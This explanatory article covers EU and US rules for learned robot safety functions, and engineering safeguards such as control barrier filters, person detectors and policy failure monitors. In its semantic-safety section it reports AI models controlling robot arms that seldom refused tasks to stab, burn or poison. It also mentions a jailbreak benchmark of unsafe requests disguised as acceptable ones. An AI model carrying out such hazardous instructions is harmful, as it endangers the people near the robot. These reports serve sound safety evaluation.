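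Suppose a warehouse retrains a robot arm's policy so that the arm can serve a second conveyor. The arm now swings across a walkway, so the warehouse has to connect a new light curtain to the safety controller. If the manufacturer hadn't planned for this change, the warehouse has made a substantial modification.

A weekly update that the manufacturer planned for is not a substantial modification, even if it changes the arm's route considerably. Read literally, the definition also excludes an unplanned update if the warehouse can remove the extra risk by lowering an existing speed limit, because this adds no guard or protective device. The test therefore does not cover every update that invalidates earlier safety evidence, such as contact-force measurements, and whoever makes an update it does not cover does not become a manufacturer.

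Manufacturers have a reason to describe their planned updates broadly. However, according to the EU Regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), the risk assessment should also cover foreseen software updates. A plan to add new box sizes under the same limits on speed, load and reach would be much more useful to an assessor than a plan for "better performance", which would contain almost nothing to assess.

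### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025) notes that most deployed machine-learning systems adjust their parameters during training but not after deployment. The rules therefore cover most learned safety functions if the term includes learning during training, but only a few unusual products if it requires learning after deployment.

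On the narrow reading, the term covers only software that keeps changing in use. That reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, since a frozen network no longer evolves. It also fits the parts of Annex III that deal with a machine's learning phase and the intended evolution of its behaviour during its life. The recitals exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions" from compulsory third-party assessment. A supplier can argue that a frozen network is incapable of learning once it leaves the factory.

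On the broad reading, training before delivery is enough. The same exclusion can support this view, because a trained network gets its behaviour from data rather than from step-by-step programming. According to the recitals, the EU wanted outside assessment because such systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and may be connected to other systems. A frozen person detector can have all of these properties, and it can overlook someone in an unusual coat even though it no longer learns.

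*UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), by the international law firm Gowling WLG, reads the law broadly, saying that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body. But it also describes self-evolving machinery as machinery whose behaviour evolves during operation, which fits the narrow reading better. Recitals can help a court interpret a law, but they can't settle the question as an explicit definition would.

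The practical difference depends on how the manufacturer sells the network.

| Learned software | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy that moves an arm behind conventional safeguards | No compulsory notified body | No compulsory notified body, but the Annex III duties on self-evolving behaviour may apply |
| Frozen person detector sold as a separate safety component | Notified body unless harmonised standards cover the detector fully | Notified body in every case |
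| Frozen person detector that a robot maker builds into its own robot | The maker can probably assess it alone | Notified body for the detector |
| Person detector that keeps learning in use | Notified body | Notified body |

The narrow reading offers only limited help to the maker of a separate detector. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect people, whatever technology they use. Their manufacturer can avoid using a notified body only by following harmonised standards that are specific to the product category and cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the Regulation yet. The dispute therefore matters most to a robot maker that builds a frozen detector into its own machine.

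The broad reading fits the EU's stated reasons better, but the narrow one fits the term itself. Until the European Commission or a court chooses between them, a maker that sells a robot with a built-in frozen detector but without a notified body's certificate may have to stop selling it. Involving a notified body takes time and money, but it satisfies either reading.

Under the narrow reading, a supplier could also avoid compulsory assessment by replacing continual learning with frequent updates. If it updated the detector weekly, each version would be frozen, but the detector's behaviour would change 52 times a year. If the supplier planned the updates and described them in advance, they might not count as substantial modifications either. This is a good reason to check a product's update schedule as well as whether it learns on site.

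### What changed in 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems. A learned safety component in a machine could have come under both this law and EU machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has applied since 27 July 2026 and moves machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements therefore no longer apply directly to machinery.

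The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are laws it adopts under powers from the European Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that their high-risk systems comply. EUROGIP expects manufacturers to avoid a separate assessment under each law, but notes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the proposal to move machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

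Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the change leaves workers without equivalent protection for two years. In its hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a worker and does not apply the emergency brake, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure. The AI Act's rules on data governance and quality management would address some of these problems, but the Machinery Regulation has no detailed equivalent.

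The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in products until 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had the same two-year wait if it had stayed in Section A. There, the requirements would have taken effect automatically. Now that machinery is in Section B, they will apply from that date only if the Commission adopts them on time and neither the Parliament nor the Council objects.

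From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's own requirements will fill part of the gap. If the forklift's detector counts as self-evolving, it will need third-party assessment and a record of its safety-related decisions. If it is frozen and the narrow reading is correct, neither requirement will apply, but the general duty to prevent hazardous faults still will. Social Europe's example is therefore most worrying for systems whose status is disputed.

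The Omnibus also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, but includes AI whose failure would endanger people. Software that only shortens a robot arm's route behind a fence is therefore excluded, while a neural network that triggers emergency braking is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury.

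The Omnibus did not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date, which an explanatory note from the Northern Ireland Assembly still gives as 20 January 2027. According to IBF Solutions, industry had asked to delay the AI provisions until at least 24 months after work on their interpretation is finished. Another proposal, Omnibus IV, concerns electronic declarations of conformity and does not exempt learned safety functions. FEM's *Machinery sector only industry excluded from transition period in Omnibus IV*, a joint statement by manufacturers, objects that other sectors would get a two-year transition while machinery makers would get none.

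### The position in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Federal law doesn't generally require a third party to approve an industrial robot before sale. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and instead enforces duties that apply to employers across many industries.

The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must show that such a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that a feasible way existed to remove or substantially reduce it.

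ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is a consensus standard, not federal law, but OSHA can use such standards as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. Recognition is harder to prove for hazards specific to retraining if no standard describes them. An employer's own records may be more useful in those cases. If a log shows that an arm began hitting its boundary every minute after an update, the employer can hardly claim that nobody knew about the change.

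OSHA's lockout rule covers servicing and maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. The employer has to isolate the machine from its energy sources. Push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices don't count as isolation, so neither pausing a learned policy nor commanding the robot to hold still is a lockout, however reliably the robot has followed that command before.

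The lockout rule has an exception for minor tasks during normal production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. Clearing a dropped parcel might qualify if opening the gate reliably stops the arm. Repairing the gripper would normally require a lockout. If the robot dropped more parcels after a software update, workers would go through the gate more often, relying on the gate stop instead of a lockout.

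These duties fall on the employer, even when a supplier retrains the robot remotely. A warehouse operator in Ohio could install a frozen person detector without the outside assessment that the same product might need in Germany, but it would still have to protect its workers from the detector's recognised weaknesses.

### Whether a neural network should guard people

Some engineers believe that AI should never perform a safety function. Their best argument is that AI may fail to respond to something unfamiliar. A laser scanner measures distance, so anything solid in its field can stop the arm, whether or not anyone anticipated it. An AI person detector has to recognise a person first, so an unusual posture or a large box in someone's arms may prevent the stop when it is most needed.

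Repeated images help only if the detector's mistakes are independent. Suppose a network misses a person in 1% of images, checks ten images a second and has half a second to trigger a stop. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all five images is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. But if the network misses someone because a grey jacket blends into a grey wall, it will probably miss them in the next four images too, and in the worst case the chance of missing them in all five remains 1%.

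If ten people enter the zone every hour, a safety function with an average accuracy of 99% could miss one entry in a billion hours if its errors don't cluster, or one every ten hours if they do. PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so the same average accuracy could easily meet that limit or fall far short of it. Proving the better case by testing alone would take millions of hours. Running two copies of the same network wouldn't solve the problem, because both could miss the same person.

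The argument for AI detection is that it could overcome some limits of conventional devices. A typical safety scanner monitors a flat plane near the floor and can't distinguish a person from a pallet. A mobile robot may therefore stop for every pallet, and frequent stops tempt staff to reduce or bypass the protection. A camera system that located people and their body parts could let the robot keep working near goods, slow down for a person and apply the stricter contact limit only when a face was nearby.

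The two sides disagree less about a network that can only add protection. Suppose the scanner keeps its full stopping zone, and a network can also stop the arm when it detects someone reaching over the scanner's plane. If the network misses that person, they are no worse off than with the scanner alone. False alarms could still cause trouble, for example if a sudden stop made the gripper drop its load.

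The objection is much stronger when a network can cancel a conventional stop. If the network mistakes a person for a pallet and tells the robot to keep moving, that one error removes protection the person would otherwise have had. The integrator of such a system would therefore need evidence that the complete detection function works under the lighting, clothing and obstructions at that site. A second sensor with different weaknesses, such as radar, could help, provided it can stop the robot regardless of the network's output.

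The AI chipmaker NVIDIA offers Halos, a package of chips, software and inspection services for building safety-related AI systems, which it extended from self-driving cars to robots in 2025. The ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited the Halos inspection laboratory as competent to carry out inspections, but this accreditation doesn't certify participating companies' robots. A chip's safety certificate can cover its ability to detect its own faults, but not whether a neural network running on it will recognise a kneeling worker.

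Agility Robotics, the maker of the warehouse humanoid Digit, has argued that robots need to detect people to work outside separated areas. In 2025 it presented a Digit that could safely share space with people as a future product, which does not show that this function has been certified. A legged robot also needs rules for stopping without falling. Buyers of any robot meant to share space with people should ask for a certificate that covers every step from the camera's detection of a person to the robot's stop. The certificate should state the safety grade achieved, the software version and the conditions in which it applies.

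## Keeping a learned policy's commands within safe limits

A person detector can usually only stop the arm. A safety filter can intervene earlier and less abruptly. It is software between the learned policy and the motors that checks each command and changes it as little as needed to stay within limits. The filter doesn't depend on how the policy produces its commands, so it can stay in place when a supplier retrains the policy.

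### One command on its way to the drives

Suppose a learned policy commands a gripper to move at 1.0 m/s towards a steel post, and the gripper is 30 cm from the margin the integrator has set around the post. A filter calculates this distance from the measured joint angles and works out how fast the gripper may approach. If 1.0 m/s is allowed, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest permitted command. The drives receive only the filter's output and adjust the motor currents to follow it. The safety controller is separate from this chain and can still cut the power if someone opens the gate.

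A filter can run much more often than the policy. If the policy issues ten commands a second and the filter makes 500 checks a second, the filter checks each command 50 times while the arm carries it out. It can therefore slow the arm partway through a movement as the gripper nears the post.

The filter also has to suit the kind of command. Kube and colleagues note that robotic foundation models can output joint velocities, forces or torques. A filter can compare a velocity with a limit directly, but for a torque it first has to predict how fast the arm will move, using a model of the arm's inertia and load. If the robot has picked up two bags instead of one, that prediction will be wrong unless a sensor measures the load.

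### Four designs

The table shows how four designs might treat the 1.0 m/s command for an arm that takes 0.15 s to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². Such an arm needs 35 cm to stop from 1.0 m/s.

| Design | Response to the command | What the filter needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Cuts the speed to a cap for the whole cell, such as 0.25 m/s | The arm's speed and position |
| Switch to a trusted controller | Rejects the command and stops the arm, because only 30 cm is available | The stopping distance with the current load and posture |
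| Shield | Blocks the command and substitutes a permitted one, such as 0.5 m/s | Which actions are permitted in every situation |
| Control barrier function | Reduces the speed to 0.6 m/s | The distance to the limit and how each command would change it |

Fixed limits are the easiest to validate, because the robot's own safety controller can enforce a speed cap and a boundary as graded safety functions. But the speed cap must suit the most dangerous place in the cell, so the arm also moves slowly where nothing is near it. Capping each velocity component separately can also change the arm's direction. If the policy commands 0.8 m/s forwards and 0.2 m/s sideways, and the filter clips each value to 0.25 m/s, the gripper moves at 39 degrees from straight ahead instead of 14. Scaling both values by the same factor avoids this.

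A switching design called a Simplex architecture lets the policy control the arm as long as a simple, trusted controller could still bring the arm to safety. The trusted controller may do nothing except brake, so engineers can analyse it thoroughly without analysing the policy. They still have to decide when it should take over. If they underestimate the stopping distance, it will take over too late. They also need a rule for returning control, because a policy that regains it immediately may repeat the rejected command, making the arm jerk as control switches back and forth.

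A shield specifies which actions are permitted in each situation, often calculated in advance from a model of the robot and its surroundings. Shields work well for discrete choices. For example, a shield can forbid the gripper to open anywhere except over the conveyor, which prevents the policy from releasing a part in mid-swing. A boundary on the arm's reach can't do that. Shields are harder to calculate for continuous motion. Dividing the range of each of six joints into 20 positions gives 64 million combinations, and adding 20 speeds for each joint gives about 4 quadrillion.

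*LEASH* (2026) describes a related safety layer for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models. Its planner and three checking gates share one set of safety rules. This keeps the gates consistent, but a hazard missing from the rules could pass all three. The gates therefore add less protection than three independent checks would.

### The barrier condition in one dimension

A control barrier function measures how much room the robot has left. In the example, this is the spare distance h between the gripper and the margin around the post. The arm is within its limits as long as h is not negative. If the gripper approaches at speed v, the spare distance shrinks at the same rate:

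dh/dt = −v

The barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink, and the limit becomes stricter as h gets smaller:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses, measured per second. Substituting −v for dh/dt gives

v ≤ γh

With γ = 2 per second and h = 0.3 m, the filter cuts the commanded speed from 1.0 m/s to 0.6 m/s, the highest it permits. At 1.0 m/s, the gripper would have reached the margin in 0.3 s. The permitted speed falls to 0.4 m/s at 20 cm from the margin and 0.1 m/s at 5 cm. If the policy keeps commanding 1.0 m/s, the remaining distance after t seconds is 0.3e^(−2t) metres. This is about 4 cm after one second and 0.5 cm after two, and it never reaches zero.

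A higher γ lets the arm approach faster and brake later. It also requires a digital filter to recalculate more often, because the filter holds each speed until its next calculation. If it recalculates ten times a second, a γ of 2 leaves 80% of the spare distance after each step. With a γ of 15, the first step would carry the gripper past the margin by half the original spare distance.

In more than one dimension, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. It looks for the command u that will

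minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to n·u ≤ γh

where u_policy is the policy's command and n is the direction towards the post. If the policy commands 1.0 m/s towards the post and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter passes 0.6 m/s and 0.5 m/s. The gripper can then slide past the post instead of stopping in front of it.

A person who walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s reduces h even if the arm is still. With h = 0.3 m and γ = 2, the arm can meet the condition only by retreating at 1.0 m/s or faster. It may have no room to retreat, or a second person may be standing behind it. In either case the filter has no permitted command, so it needs a fallback such as braking as hard as possible.

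### Braking capacity and sensing delay

The condition v ≤ γh assumes the arm can change speed instantly. With γ = 5, it permits 1.5 m/s at a spare distance of 30 cm. An arm that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 45 cm to stop from that speed, so it would go 15 cm into the margin even if it braked immediately. With γ = 2, the condition permits only 0.6 m/s at the same distance, and the arm can stop from that speed in 7 cm.

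Any delay before braking begins reduces the distance left for stopping. If the sensors and computer take 0.15 s to respond, a gripper at 0.6 m/s moves another 9 cm in that time, and a person walking towards it covers 24 cm. The gap between them shrinks by 33 cm, which is more than the entire spare distance.

A filter that ignores both effects can satisfy its own constraint and still let the arm hit someone. Engineers can include them by defining h as the distance that would be left after a complete stop. As in the separation formula, they subtract the distances that the arm and the person travel while the arm reacts and brakes. With the values above, a spare distance of 30 cm then lets the arm move at only 0.07 m/s, instead of 0.6 m/s, towards someone who is walking closer.

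### Separation monitoring as a barrier function

Parma and colleagues built this kind of prediction into a filter for a UR10e arm hanging from a ceiling. A stereo camera tracked 18 points on a person's body, and a second sensor that combined radar with a camera checked the person's position. Five hundred times a second, the controller predicted how close the person and the arm would come if the arm made a worst-case stop and the person kept accelerating at the current rate. The barrier function h was the predicted minimum distance minus a 25 cm allowance.

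In their four-hour simulation, the team compared three controllers on the same pick-and-place path. The baseline stayed on the path and slowed down according to the standard speed formula. The other two used the barrier function. The second could leave the path to avoid the person, while the third could slow down along the path and deviate only within a narrow tube around it.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Mean error from the path |
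|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 | 100% | No deviation allowed |
| Barrier function, free to deviate | 994 | 62.91% | 3.84 cm |
| Barrier function with tube | 789 | 92.91% | 1.43 cm |

The tube reduced the mean error by 63% compared with the controller that was free to deviate. In tests on the real arm, it reduced the mean error by 51%, from 2.32 cm to 1.13 cm.

The freely deviating controller completed the most laps, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints, and a missed waypoint could mean a missed pick. Multiplying the laps by the share of waypoints reached gives the equivalent of about 733 full laps for the tube controller, 625 for the freely deviating one and 41 for the baseline. The freely deviating controller also swung into the operator's workspace while avoiding the person. Some of the gain over the baseline comes from better information, because both barrier controllers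 used the person's measured acceleration.

Parma and colleagues don't report how often each controller violated the separation limit, so readers can't weigh the extra laps against any extra violations. Their record of a real test with the tube controller shows violations, during which h was negative. A negative h means that the arm has used up some of the 25 cm allowance, not that it has touched anyone. In some of these intervals the arm was already moving away from the person, but in others it was still moving towards them because they had approached too quickly for it to reverse in time. The team suggests increasing the allowance, which would reduce productivity somewhat.

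The intervals with negative h show that the method's safety guarantee depends on its assumptions, although the paper concludes that the method "mathematically guarantees safety". The person has to move as predicted, the arm has to be able to carry out the command, and the calculation has to finish on time. The calculation missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour, and the controller then reused its previous command. Reusing a command for 2 milliseconds may be harmless, but a safety assessment would have to show that.

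A filter doesn't become a certified safety function just because it uses the separation formula. The experiment ran Python software on a desktop processor, and the team doesn't claim a Performance Level for it. In a factory, the integrator could use such a filter to avoid unnecessary stops while relying on a certified scanner and safety controller to protect people. The arm could then move no faster and get no closer to people than the certified system allows, which would remove some of the gain in laps.

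### Filters around learned manipulation policies

The UR10e followed a planned path and could return to it after a detour. A learned policy may not recover as easily, because the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data.

Researchers have tested filters with learned policies on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO simulation with obstacles added to each task. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports three measures: how often the robot completes the task, how often it touches an obstacle, and how often it completes the task without touching one, called the safe success rate. A filter can raise the safe success rate even if it lowers total success. Suppose a policy completes 80 of 100 attempts but hits something in 50 of those 80, so its safe success rate is 30%. If a filter lowers total success to 60% but prevents every collision, the safe success rate doubles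 to 60%.

*VLPSA* (2026) found a similar pattern with a filter that protects the whole arm, not just the gripper. On the tasks that vary the objects, the filter lowered the vision-language-action model's success rate but nearly doubled its safe success rate. Across all tasks, the filter raised the success rate as well. The trade-off therefore depends on the task, and the average success rate can rise even if the rate falls on the tasks that a particular factory needs.

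The failures in *VLPSA* show how a filter and a policy can conflict. The filter pushed the arm off its path, and the policy then tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked the arm from touching. The arm stayed safe but couldn't finish the job, and in a warehouse someone might have to go in and clear the blockage.

Some collisions remained even with the filter. *VLPSA* attributes one group of them to the simulator, whose invisible collision shapes can be larger than the objects on screen. When the arm touched one of these shapes, it no longer moved at its commanded speed, and the resulting error could carry it into the visible object. A filter can prevent a collision only if the arm roughly follows the filter's commands, and a real arm that snags on a cable would also fail to do so.

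A filter also has to let the arm touch the object it is supposed to pick up. *Your Model Already Knows* presents a filter for π0.5, the type of network used in Erlangen, that identifies this object from the network's attention. Attention indicates which parts of the image most influenced the network's calculation. At every step, the filter takes the object with the most attention as the target and removes it from the list of obstacles.

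This is convenient, but the filter then depends on the policy it is supposed to restrain. If the policy mistakes a gloved hand for a bag, the filter may remove the hand from its list of obstacles. An integrator could prevent this by never letting the filter exempt a person, but would then need a separate way to recognise people.

The quality of the camera information matters as much as the quality of the filter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested learned filters that take a written instruction about what to avoid, using the same 50 scenes per task for each filter. The filters reduced collisions compared with no filter, but those given the exact positions of obstacles completed more tasks than those using camera images. The camera-based filters still had high collision rates on one grabbing task and one wiping task.

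### Hazards that motion limits miss

A robot arm can stay within every limit on speed, distance and force and still create a hazard. It might slowly carry a leaking battery over a box of clothes with nobody within two metres, set a hot casting on cardboard, or leave a knife in a bin that a worker will later reach into without looking. The robot that punctured a can of bear repellent could have done so at low speed and far from the people who inhaled the spray.

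The same instruction can be safe in one scene and dangerous in another. For example, "Put the box on the shelf" is dangerous if the shelf is a heater. *GuardianBench* (2026) tests whether AI models notice such differences before the robot acts, and notes that low-level motion limits don't measure this ability.

Engineers can write limits for some of these hazards. For example, a filter can keep a cup of acid upright by limiting its tilt. But someone has to think of the hazard first, and a sensor has to measure the relevant quantity. A distance sensor can't detect that the liquid under a box came from a battery.

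### How well AI models recognise physical danger

A semantic safety check uses an AI model to judge whether an action makes sense in its surroundings. For example, it might stop a robot from lifting a leaking box. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind combines this kind of reasoning with lower-level safety systems that the model can trigger, such as collision avoidance.

Google DeepMind measures semantic safety with a series of tests called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version and also tested robot constitutions, which are written rules of behaviour that engineers add to the AI model's instructions. Automatically amending one constitution raised its alignment score on the tests from 68.7% to 80.6%, so the model still judged wrongly almost one time in five.

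*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version based partly on injury reports from American hospitals. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each image paired with a physical limit that the robot must respect. For example, the model is told that each robot arm can lift 10 kg and must point to the objects that the robot can handle. People labelled the correct answers.

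The best models of September 2025 identified the type of danger in written scenarios with an average accuracy of 92.3%. They were worse at judging whether an action would make an injury more or less likely, with a top score of 74%. Two of the three leading models were 27% and 40% less accurate on video than on text. In the tests of physical limits, the models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Errors were most common for limits involving the gripper's type and shape, which an industrial robot would need to get right on every pick.

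The models also had to name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 s on average, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 1.2 metres. Its answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. Jindal and colleagues found that models made fewer mistakes when they had more time to reason, but a long answer takes too much time when a robot arm is already moving.

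These models are now more than a year old, but AI models still make frequent errors in newer tests. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 1,092 single scenes and 540 longer sequences of actions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, made a completely correct decision in 56.1% of the scenes and 61.5% of the sequences. A partly wrong decision isn't necessarily dangerous, so these figures don't measure how often the model would cause an accident.

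Recognising danger in a test also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse to act. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the group Robocurve gave three AI models control of real pairs of robot arms and asked them to perform five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused the task every time, and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials. The number of refusals doesn't show how many tasks the models completed or whether they would have injured anyone, since a model may have failed at some tasks without refusing them.

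### Google DeepMind's latest safety results

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the reasoning model that plans a robot's steps and calls other software to carry them out. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe requests, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain.

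Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that this reasoning model can stop a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resume work on its own once the area is clear. They also tested how well the model finds the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It succeeded in 91.3% of cases, with an average error of 0.96 s. A similar delay in detecting someone near a moving arm could be dangerous, though the test didn't measure reactions to people. Automatic restart is also risky because the robot may start moving again if the model overlooks someone crouching behind a conveyor.

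Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports the company's claim that safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures, and the increases are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If 43% is a relative increase, the rate could have risen from 30% to 43%, or from 60% to 86%.

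Infobae also reports on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which contains hundreds of unsafe requests disguised as acceptable ones. Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. This is a large improvement against deliberate deception, but a factory robot can also do harm when an honest worker gives it an ordinary instruction.

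### Why a semantic check does not replace a safety function

Even a small error rate matters when a robot repeats its work thousands of times. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. As with a person detector, test accuracy alone can't show that a semantic check would meet PL d.

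The check may also fail for the same reason as the policy. If both use the same camera and glare hides a worker's arm, the policy may command the robot to move towards the arm while the check allows the movement.

Google DeepMind doesn't offer these models as safety functions. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card in the company's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the models for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own governance system for robots, says that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify a complete system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

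A semantic check can still help before a pick, when the arm is at rest and the model has a few seconds to examine the object. If the model can only reject picks and the conventional safeguards stay in place, the main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a robot makes 8,640 picks a day, one parcel in 10,000 leaks, and the check catches 92% of leaks but wrongly rejects 1% of sound parcels. Staff would have to inspect about 86 sound parcels a day and would find a leak less than once a day, so they might soon start approving rejected parcels without looking.

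Conventional measures can handle some of these hazards more reliably. A barcode reader can keep aerosol cans out of the robot's bin if the supplier labels them correctly. A temperature sensor can block the gripper from lifting a hot casting, and engineers can calculate a failure rate for that sensor and its circuit. The semantic check then has to catch only the hazards that no simple sensor can detect, such as an unlabelled box with a damp corner.

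## Detecting unplanned behaviour while the robot works

A safety filter changes a dangerous command before the arm carries it out, but only if an engineer has written a limit for that danger. Detectors check for signs of trouble while the robot works. Some sense people near the arm, some measure the arm's motion and torque, and others estimate whether the learned policy is about to fail. Sensors for people and arm motion are often part of graded safety functions. Policy monitors are mostly research software, and their alarms are wrong far more often.

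### People near the arm

A light curtain consists of two posts with a row of infrared beams between them. When a hand blocks a beam, the safety controller stops the arm. If the beams are far apart, a hand can reach further in before it blocks one, so the curtain has to stand further from the arm. Under ISO 13855, the integrator adds 8 mm of distance for every millimetre by which the thickness of the smallest detectable object exceeds 14 mm. A curtain that detects objects down to 30 mm thick therefore has to stand 128 mm further from the arm than one that detects objects down to 14 mm.

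A light curtain stops detecting a person once they have walked through it and its beams are clear again. A laser scanner can detect someone who stays in the area it covers, though only at the height of its beam. It sends out pulses of infrared light in a fan and times their reflections. A pulse takes 20 billionths of a second to reach an object three metres away and return.

Radar is most sensitive to things that move, and it works through dust and steam that can blind optical sensors. Some safety radars detect the slight movements of a person standing still, so an integrator can use one to block a restart while someone is in the cell. Cameras can locate a person in three dimensions. Parma and colleagues credit a 2022 technical specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3, with bringing to market certified sensors that track people in real time.

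Retraining the policy doesn't affect any of these sensors, but they also give no warning that the arm is about to drop a parcel.

### Contact that the motors don't explain

The robot's controller measures the angle and speed of every joint and can stop the arm if it moves too fast or strays from its commanded path. Torque can also reveal contact. If someone leans on a moving arm, the motors need a different torque to keep it on course. Calculating the expected torque directly would require the acceleration of each joint, which is hard to obtain from noisy measurements. A momentum observer avoids this by working with momentum, which depends only on position and speed:

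p = M(q) q̇

Here q stands for the joint angles and q̇ for their speeds. M is the arm's inertia, which changes with its posture. If nothing touches the arm, its momentum changes only because of the motor torque τ and known effects such as gravity and friction, grouped here as n. The observer adds up these expected changes and compares the total with the actual momentum:

r(t) = K [p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ − n + r) dt]

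The integral runs from the start of the motion to the present. The remainder r is the observer's estimate of the torque from outside contact. It approaches the true contact torque with a delay of about 1/K seconds, and the robot stops when r passes a threshold.

Suppose K is 50 per second and someone pushes with 40 newtons, half a metre from the joint, producing a contact torque of 20 newton metres. The observer detects the push after about 6 milliseconds if the threshold is 5 newton metres, and after about 28 milliseconds if it is 15. Typical detection times therefore range from a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds, and a push that produces less torque than the threshold never triggers a stop. A higher K shortens the delay but lets more sensor noise through.

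Even instant detection would hardly reduce the peak force of the first impact. In the earlier example of a 10 kg robot striking a free hand, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact. An arm braking at 2.5 m/s² slows by only 1 cm/s in that time. The speed limit therefore has to keep the first peak acceptable, and the observer is useful mainly for stopping the arm from continuing to press on someone.

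Any error in the model of the arm also affects r. Suppose a learned policy picks up two parts instead of one, so the arm carries 2 kg more than the model assumes, 0.8 m from the shoulder joint. Gravity adds nearly 16 newton metres of unexplained torque. With a threshold of 5 newton metres, the arm stops although nobody has touched it. An engineer might raise the threshold to 20 newton metres to prevent this, but the arm then becomes less sensitive to people. If it comes down on a hand 0.8 m from the joint, the hand's upward push normally has to reach 25 newtons to trigger a stop. The extra load cancels part of that push, so a stop now takes about 45 newtons. For a hand trapped only 0.2 m from the joint, it takes about 180 newtons, which is above the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand.

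Deliberate contact raises a similar problem. Pushing a memory card into its slot produces outside torque, so the engineer has to allow more force during insertion or give the observer the expected torque.

### Signs that a policy is about to fail

A robot can close its gripper beside a parcel and move the empty gripper to the conveyor without exceeding any speed or torque limit. To catch such failures, researchers look for unfamiliar camera images, uncertain commands or a lack of progress.

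FAIL-Detect, from the Toyota Research Institute, learns only from successful runs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to convert familiar observations into random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to land unusually far from the centre of the noise, and this distance is the warning score. They compared this score with others on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a pair of Franka arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill.

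Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of successful runs it does not flag. Guessing gives 50%. The best-performing score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since a factory would have to choose its score beforehand. On average, the best detection times were shorter than a successful run, so an alarm could save time even if it came after the mistake.

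A policy may cope with an unfamiliar image, so *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines a check for unfamiliar images with a measure of uncertainty about the next movement. Its method, FIPER, has the policy generate a batch of possible movements for the same image and measures how scattered they are. The measure allows for two tight clusters of movements that can both be good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

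FIPER was tested on three simulated tasks and two real ones: folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The table shows how the results changed with the alarm rule.

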